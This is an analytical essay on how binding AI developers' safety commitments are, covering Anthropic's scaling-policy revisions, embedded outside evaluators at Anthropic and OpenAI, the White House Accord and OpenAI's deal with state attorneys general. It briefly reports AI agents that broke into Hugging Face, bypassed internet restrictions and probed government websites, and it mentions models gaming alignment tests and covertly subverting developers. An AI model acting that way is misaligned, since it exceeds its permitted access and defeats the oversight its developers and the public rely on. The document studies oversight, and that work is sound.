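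Another footnote reversed the 2023 position on competitors. Anthropic wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge how high that risk was and press the US government to regulate. So the duty to pause already depended on competitors' behaviour 16 months before version 3.0, although few readers of the main text would have noticed.

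Anthropic's reasons for the 2024 rewrite were mostly practical. Specific test methods went out of date, and the three-month schedule led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Anthropic also admitted some breaches in its account of the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. The new policy lengthened the interval between tests to six months and dropped the numerical margin, which Anthropic said the science could not support.

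Even if all of that is true, outsiders can't tell whether a company that misses its own deadline and then extends it has learned something or lowered its standard to match its performance.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy shows how a developer can weaken a promise to pause without rewording it. Anthropic changed a footnote listing which thieves ASL-3 security did not have to stop. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded any insider who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic described this as a minor revision. Since the duty to pause lasted only until ASL-3 security was in place, an easier security standard meant a shorter pause or none. Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. It is unknown whether the old standard would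 have delayed the release.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic released the model without having published the ASL-4 tests it had promised in 2023. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that these were high-level descriptions, and that the original promise had also included detailed tests for warning signs. On this evidence, Anthropic followed the policy in force in May 2025 but not the plan it had announced in 2023.

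### The lead over competitors

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what its competitors did from those it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's policy still requires it to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as able to compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor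 with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

This does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The pressure to continue is greatest in such a race, yet Anthropic does not have to delay. It also would not have to delay in the case of the 60-day stop, where a competitor is about to release a new model. The arrangement resembles the compatibility clause with a "competitive position" exception, and in both the developer decides whether the exception applies.

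The effect of uncertainty has changed too. Under the 2024 policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it and take more precautions. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so doubt about them leaves it free to continue. It expects that in many cases "we will not have enough information" to know which situation it is in.

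Some changes tightened the policy. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the claim that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. The Trust can therefore veto that use of the argument, but not amendments to the policy. A revision in April 2026 also let the Trust demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers.

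Another revision that month stated explicitly that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, goes slightly further, stating that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its commitments do not cover. Any company is free to consider pausing, so this adds little that a customer or a government could rely on.

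### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic justified version 3.0 by citing a collective-action problem, in which the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. A unilateral pause could therefore leave the world less safe.

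This argument is serious and might be correct. That depends on how far ahead the careless developers would get during a pause, and on whether a pause would persuade anyone else to stop or a government to act. Anthropic estimated neither, and acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It had also considered competitors in 2023 and reached the opposite conclusion, refusing to take their risks into account in order to avoid a "race to the bottom". In 2026 it used the same phrase to explain why it was tying some of its commitments to what competitors do.

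Anthropic was more open about who should make these decisions. It wrote that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations was "likely via governance of all relevant frontier AI developers by third parties", who would judge whether each developer's safety arguments were adequate. It did not offer to accept such a judge unilaterally. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make "the ultimate determination" about risk and whether to go ahead. Outside reviewers may recommend ways to reduce the risk, but Anthropic may reject them.

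Obsolete, written nine months before version 3.0, accepted that a safety plan should change as evidence comes in, but criticized Anthropic for not clearly separating clarifying a commitment from abandoning one. It also quoted a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company, who said in February 2024 that voluntary governance would work only for a time, and that competition would take over as AI approached human level. Version 3.0 roughly matches that prediction, although Anthropic would say that it had found a flaw in the old policy rather than given in to pressure.

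When Obsolete asked what a commitment meant if the company could retract it, the spokesperson disputed that it "can be updated at any time" and pointed to the procedure for making changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it in consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text with a record of the differences.

This procedure makes it hard for Anthropic to weaken its policy secretly, but it gives nobody outside the company's management and board the power to stop an amendment. It also doesn't guarantee advance warning. In 2024 Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, but version 3.0 allows it to publish them on the day they take effect.

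### Was it a commitment?

The Responsible Scaling Policy bound Anthropic more than a statement of present intent would have, since such a statement lapses when the company changes its mind. Managers could not depart from the policy without breaking a published rule or getting the board to change it, and employees had a channel for reporting breaches. Under the policy, Anthropic also applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, even though it had expected that level of security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

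Anthropic's scaling policy was not a precommitment, because Anthropic kept the option of rewriting it. The policy bound the managers until the board amended it, but it did not bind the board. Someone who turned down another job in 2023 because Anthropic had promised to pause could not hold Anthropic to the original wording.

The power to amend also gives a developer an easier way out of a promise than breaking it. A developer that expects to refuse a burdensome pause does better to change the rule in advance, because an amendment, unlike a breach, can be presented as the result of learning. But an early amendment is also more honest than a late breach. Governments and customers who read version 3.0 know not to count on Anthropic to pause in a close race, and can plan accordingly.

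A stricter amendment rule would have made the 2023 promise much stronger without specifying the content of ASL-4 in advance. The rule could have given the Trust a veto over any change that weakened the policy, or delayed such changes by a year, which would have made them of little use for escaping a 60-day stop.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

Anthropic's policy was at least precise enough for readers to see what had changed. The commitments that AI companies began making to the White House in July 2023 were vaguer, and nobody set up a system to check whether the companies kept them. To score the commitments for their August 2025 study, Wang and colleagues first had to turn 30 phrases from the text into yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats.

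Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The average is slightly inflated. Scores were highest for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which half of the companies passed automatically because they had no models that produced either.

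The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. That figure comes from the abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper, while the results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because only five companies scored above zero and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average can be at most 20.8%. The average for third-party reporting, which mostly means paying outsiders to find and report flaws, was 34%, and eight companies scored zero.

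A zero is stronger evidence of neglect when the company had a reason to publish. A company that offers a reward for finding flaws will normally advertise it, because the reward is useless if nobody has heard of it, so a zero there probably means that the company offers none. A detailed description of security defences, however, could help a thief. The zeros for model weights are therefore weaker evidence of neglect, though Wang and colleagues note that at least one company disclosed something on each of the three indicators.

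High scores are also ambiguous. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell them. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Scoring by disclosure can show which companies have given the public grounds to believe them, but not whether a promise changed what a company did or whether the company would keep it if that required a large sacrifice.

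### The stops of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work that mattered to them. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

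OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

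These decisions are evidence that a developer can stop alone despite competition. They are weaker evidence that a developer would obey an evaluator, because each company had concluded for itself that something was wrong, and continuing after such public failures would also have hurt it. No event in 2026 tested what a developer does when it thinks the evaluator is wrong, as in the 60-day dispute.

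The companies also decided for themselves when to resume. OpenAI said it would end the September pause once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. As of 7 October, it does not appear to have announced a restart. Neither its agreement to admit embedded evaluators nor the voluntary White House Accord it signed in September lets any outsider extend the pause.

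## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model and gave its developer an opinion. In late 2025, OpenAI described its practice as open-ended testing, in which outside teams used their own methods to reach "a claim or assessment" about a particular capability. For GPT-5, the capabilities tested included working alone on long tasks, deceiving overseers and hacking.

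In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices. An evaluator might well discover the fault in the 60-day example on its own, but the agreements, as reported, still let the developer decide what to do about the fault.

### A summer pilot

OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring internal AI agents between 21 July and 11 August. Both researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal those redactions.

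The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had less time. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

After the monitoring pilot, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two nonprofits said they had not verified this. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was wrong, but its statement is the only evidence the public has. In the 60-day example, the stop lasts until the monitoring works again, so an evaluator must be able to check the repair to know when the stop should end.

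### Two pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, the only one a company can take without its rivals or a government, though that step doesn't by itself slow anyone down.

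OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access", which describes how much an evaluator can see. Most employees of an AI company cannot stop a training run, so an evaluator with the same access would have no power to give the 60-day order.

Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The principles define a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and a safety case as a structured argument, made up of such claims, that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence in its safety cases was sound and whether its teams had followed the conditions in those cases.

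This could be a demanding test. If a safety case for a training run assumed that monitoring worked, an assessor who found that it didn't would have shown that OpenAI's argument for the run had failed. That is about as strong as a finding can be without directing the developer to act. But the principles also give developers time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, and let them request redactions.

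### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) calls it voluntary and notes that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". NDTV Profit reported that he also called it "morally binding".

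The companies promised four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They must also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and "that any issues are remediated".
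3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and sees to it that the company remedies any issues they identify.

Unlike many assurance schemes, the Accord requires signatories to act on the problems they learn about. A signatory that knowingly left a safeguard broken would violate its commitment. But the outside auditor has no part in choosing the remedy. The internal team and the board committee choose it, and they also decide when the problem is solved.

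The auditor also checks only whether controls operate as the developer intended. Controls can pass that check and still be too weak, and an auditor who kept to the text would have no reason to object. The Accord does not set a common outside standard either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves, though they wrote that it might one day make sense to turn the four steps into law.

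### Anthropic's terms with METR

Negotiations with the evaluators were mostly about publication. In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they were worried about their trade secrets. Some of the intellectual property a company considers most valuable also bears on how dangerous its models are, so this concern is hard to separate from the evaluators' work. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic then became more flexible.

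Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. As CNA reported, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

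This is a large change from the summer pilot at OpenAI. An evaluator that can say "Anthropic removed a passage here, and we don't think it should have" has some protection against redactions that merely spare the company embarrassment.

METR's terms are the most generous of three tiers Anthropic is developing. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and nearly as much access as an employee.

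SecureBio, the nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, started in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. It is reasonable to start small with a new evaluator, but SecureBio is criticising Anthropic's work while Anthropic decides whether to expand its role. That could lead a reviewer to soften its criticism even if nobody asks it to.

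### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization has its own task and terms.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
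| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish some findings |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and test its monitoring again | Sets its own priorities within agreed access, resources and safety arrangements |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six-week pilot on site |

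According to the OpenAI text that thezvi quotes, Apollo will examine four specific claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it wanted to learn how well OpenAI's tests measure the behaviours they are meant to.

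METR had published its proposal for a good assessment on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms. It proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that its first assessment with METR would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal. METR did not ask for the power to direct a developer in any of these reported proposals.

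Critics soon compared the agreements with Altman's pledge. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story on Boise State Public Radio's site, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She suggested that someone who could talk only to approved colleagues and couldn't read Slack would hardly be an employee. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the groups investigating the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI fired him, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

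OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Both accounts can be true, because the assessors may see a great deal that matters and still see much less than an employee would. Korbak and Mother Jones made similar criticisms, and in its reply OpenAI didn't dispute the gap they describe. Korbak may have a grievance, and Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Thezvi, who praised the choice of assessors, reached the same conclusion as Korbak and hoped the pilot would lead to something closer to the pledge.

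A company that has made several overlapping promises can choose which one to be judged by, and OpenAI chose one other than Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord is far easier to satisfy than the pledge because it asks only for independent assessments of a company's controls and doesn't specify how much the assessor must see.

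### The 60-day stop under each agreement

Suppose an evaluator at one of these companies finds the gap in the monitoring and concludes that the training run must stop for 60 days.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator could do | What the reported terms would require of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Report privately; publish a broad summary that OpenAI may redact | Nothing |
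| First tier at Anthropic | Report privately; publish if Anthropic approves | Nothing |
| METR at Anthropic | Publish, subject to narrow redactions that METR may dispute | Nothing |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Publish in one of its two reports, and explain how redactions affect it | Nothing |
| External auditor under the Accord | Report to the board committee | Remedy the fault, in a way the developer chooses |

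At Anthropic, METR would have a good chance of noticing the fault. It could tell the company's managers that the run should stop and, if they refused, tell the public, but the managers would still decide whether to stop it. The reported terms are weaker than a "follow or explain" clause because they do not require Anthropic to publish a reply.

METR's planned work at OpenAI fits the example even more closely because it covers both the largest training run and the monitoring. Yet as reported, METR would again have no way to halt the run. The shorter engagements could also end too soon. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, so if OpenAI stopped the run for 60 days at the start of the pilot, the pilot would end before the run restarted. OpenAI would need to extend the arrangement for Transluce to check the repair.

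Both companies also signed the Accord, which comes closest to imposing a duty. But the engineers who think they can fix the fault in a week would win the argument under the Accord, because they would be remedying the issue and it does not call for a stop in the meantime. The independent board committee could act as arbiter, siding with the evaluator and insisting on a longer stop, although its members would sit on the board of the company whose run they were stopping.

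The heading "Oversight and dispute resolution" in OpenAI's announcement could refer to disputes about how the assessment runs, such as whether OpenAI may withhold a document, or to disputes about what the company should do in response to a result. Only a procedure for the second kind of dispute could make the 60-day stop binding.

The dispute procedure probably concerns the conduct of the assessment, as do the neighbouring headings on scope, the secure workspace, employee discussions, conflicts of interest and publication. Neither NPR nor Mother Jones mentions any power to settle disagreements about safety measures, and OpenAI would have had good reason to advertise one when critics were accusing it of breaking a promise. This is an inference, but a duty to obey an outside arbiter would differ so much from the rest of the arrangement that someone would probably have mentioned it.

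### Publication as a sanction

An evaluator that can't order a developer to stop may still make its advice harder to refuse. It can publish that the monitoring is broken, that it advised a stop and that the developer carried on. Customers might then leave, employees might object and legislators might lose patience. A published finding can also help a public authority with enforcement powers, such as the state of California, which sued OpenAI in November over incidents that included the Hugging Face attack.

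In the earlier model, a patient developer would lose 60 by stopping when told to, and would lose trust worth 90 by refusing. But if it thinks that outsiders may not understand the finding, or may accept its excuse, it will refuse whenever it puts the chance of losing their trust below two in three.

Delaying publication also helps the developer. If publication is delayed by one period, the developer keeps its reputation for that period, and the loss falls to 0.9 × 90 = 81. After a delay of four periods the loss is 59, just less than the cost of stopping. It is sensible to give developers time to repair a fault before outsiders hear of it, but this weakens the pressure to stop the run during the repair.

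Publication has an advantage over a fixed penalty because it can punish a developer less for refusing a bad order than for refusing a good one. If the developer can show that the evaluator is wrong, readers may forgive the refusal, and the developer loses little. This requires readers who can judge the order's merits.

The agreements limit the information readers would get. Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI may request that confidential information be redacted, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. In the 60-day case, readers might learn that Apollo thinks the monitoring is inadequate and that the reasons are confidential. They would then have to choose between Apollo's judgment and OpenAI's based on reputation.

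Redaction is only part of the difficulty. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature. Companies do not usually make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because it learned in training to game such tests. Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop while everyone depends on opaque judgment. If she is right, a published recommendation to stop for 60 days would lead to a dispute over whether 60 days was the right length, which few readers could settle.

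Rules about employees' statements create another gap. Apollo cannot publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction is reasonable in that an engineer may be mistaken or may be speculating about somebody else's work. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the repair will take two months, not the estimated one week. OpenAI can decline to attest to that. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the two-month estimate on the engineer's word alone.

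Apollo might never hear from that engineer. OpenAI has a list of employees approved for interviews. If someone who is not on it approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. Few people who want to warn an outsider about their managers will want the managers to know first. METR's proposal for private interviews would deal with this problem, which matters because, according to Von Arx, employees tell assessors what the assessors have missed.

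Anthropic and OpenAI also select their evaluators, and in many cases OpenAI approves the individual team members, according to Mother Jones. Neither company has to invite an evaluator back, and an evaluator planning a second assessment knows this while writing the first report. Bank examiners largely avoid this worry because banks do not invite them. A developer that dropped an evaluator after a harsh report would look bad, but it could let a pilot end without giving a reason.

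Evaluators have so far been able to get developers to make modest changes. In May, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR published two versions of its review, the second of which took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make. METR said that it expected the public version of Anthropic's report to reflect those changes, and that it would revise its review again if the final text affected its opinions. OpenAI reported fixing the weaknesses that METR and Redwood had found in its monitoring, although almost all the details remained private. These changes required little of the developers, so they are only weak evidence about whether a developer would comply with a 60-day stop.

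Evaluators may have gained their access partly because they did not ask for the power to give directions. A developer has less to fear from an evaluator who can only write a report than from one who can halt its largest project, and will probably show the first one more. If evaluators could give directions, developers might respond by restricting what they could see. An agreement that required a developer to follow an evaluator's directions would therefore also have to guarantee the evaluator's access in advance. Otherwise, the developer could avoid unwelcome directions by withholding the information that would prompt them.

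### Who answers for the evaluators

The more a published judgment relies on the evaluator's reputation, the more the evaluator's independence matters. On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported their three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings.

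On the same day, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would evaluate its models through Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, but it thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments in the long run.

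A direct payment does not in itself breach the letter's conditions, provided that the amount does not depend on what Faculty finds. The condition about other business is harder to meet for a large consulting company that helps clients adopt AI. Even without other business, Anthropic's share of the deal alone averages at least $200 million a year, which gives an evaluator hoping for renewal a reason not to offend its funders. Anthropic in effect acknowledged this when it said that it should not be the long-term source of the money.

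METR pays for its own work and says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

METR's answer covers only part of this charge. An investor in Anthropic is not necessarily an AI company or an executive of one, and friendships or former jobs can influence people without any payment. But a tie is not evidence of a biased finding, and METR publicly told Anthropic that the company's risk report did not support its own conclusion. A captured evaluator would probably not do that, although one critical review cannot rule out leniency elsewhere.

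If METR did favour Anthropic, it might overlook problems there and exaggerate them at OpenAI, or what it learned at OpenAI might reach a competitor. Reuters reported that AI companies have worried about evaluators carrying secrets to rivals, and OpenAI's protocols include rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Security is a related concern. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

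Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. METR's position illustrates his concern, since it is the evaluator in Anthropic's highest tier and one of the four at OpenAI. Its publication list for January to early November 2026 includes six assessments of Anthropic's models, safeguards or risk reports and two of OpenAI's. If METR's methods miss a type of risk, both companies may miss it too.

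Dividing the work among more evaluators would reduce that danger but let a developer choose the most agreeable one. The shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett favour would prevent that, but it would have much more power than METR has now. If METR mistakenly called for a 60-day stop today, Anthropic could decline and publish its reasons. If METR could order stops at both Anthropic and OpenAI, a single faulty method could halt both companies' largest training runs.

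The researchers' letter would not prevent this. Its three conditions protect the public from an evaluator that is too lenient because a developer owns or pays it. An evaluator could meet all three and still be too strict, or wrong. Guarding against that would require duties beyond the letter's minimum, such as giving reasons for an order and submitting to an appeal.

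## OpenAI's agreement with the California and Delaware attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI made safety promises to California in an agreement that ends only if both sides agree in writing. Anthropic's board, by contrast, can rewrite the company's scaling policy.

OpenAI made the promises because it wanted to restructure. A nonprofit had controlled its business through a for-profit subsidiary, and OpenAI planned to turn that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, whose law governs it, could have opposed the plan because state attorneys general supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings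 Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

Both attorneys general agreed, on conditions, not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. California's conditions are in a signed agreement, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's are in a Statement of No Objection. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, counted 20 concessions in all. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

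### A committee that can stop a release

The concession closest to an open-ended promise concerns the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board that oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee is therefore not limited to if-then commitments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Delaware's statement also recognises the power to stop a release.

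OpenAI also agreed that the nonprofit and the company would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The company therefore has to accept decisions that the committee had not yet made in October 2025. But the committee is part of the nonprofit that controls the company, so it is not an outside evaluator.

The memorandum names only the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's, but the committee's other members may sit on both. The chair may observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information the company's directors regularly receive, as well as anything else they learn about safety and security. The memorandum gives him no separate right to information that managers kept from those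 directors, although the committee may be able to demand it under its own rules.

It is unclear whether the committee could order the 60-day stop. The memorandum expressly mentions halting a release, but the stop would halt a training run. The committee could point out that its remit covers "model development and deployment" and that it has to approve the company's actions on safety. OpenAI's managers could reply that the committee's powers go "up to and including" halting a release, and no further. The contract on the approval right may settle this, but OpenAI only has to give it to California's attorney general and does not have to publish it.

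Another term requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide a safety or security question. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important concession.

In the 60-day dispute, this term would stop the directors from refusing only because a pause would cost too much revenue. They could still argue that humanity would be worse off if a less careful competitor took the lead. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for tying its own promises to what competitors do. A director who mainly cared about revenue could make the same argument, and an outsider would struggle to prove the real motive.

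| Subject | What the memorandum fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation measures | The committee may require them, including a halt to a release | Which measures, when and for how long |
| Approval of safety actions | The committee must have an "effective approval right" | Which actions need approval, and how the committee gives it |
| Reasons for safety decisions | Only the mission counts | What the mission requires in a particular case |
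| Separate directors | The committee's chair and, within a year, one more nonprofit director must stay off the company's board | Whether the second director joins the committee |
| Risks to teenagers and others | OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures" to reduce them | Almost everything |

The memorandum also requires the approval right to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, but it does not describe that practice. If the committee had rarely withheld approval before October 2025, OpenAI could argue that it had promised only a weak approval right.

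### What the attorneys general can do

The memorandum entitles California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to information and lets him take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. It does not let him order OpenAI to stop a training run, repeat a test or repair a safeguard.

The nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the nonprofit's special rights as a shareholder, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review the plan, and the nonprofit must pay their reasonable costs. But the agreement doesn't require OpenAI to wait for his approval. If he objected, he would have to persuade a court to intervene within three weeks or try to undo the change afterwards.

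His rights concerning the Safety and Security Committee are looser. OpenAI must give him advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. OpenAI must send him material amendments to the approval contract "promptly", which could mean after they take effect. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter, and OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations. But the memorandum does not specifically require OpenAI to tell him when the committee orders a measure, when the company resists one, or when AI agents escape from a test.

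Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, receives advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The other commitments that Mondaq lists from her statement protect the nonprofit's control of the company, its mission and its access to the company's resources, but none of them would let her order a safety measure.

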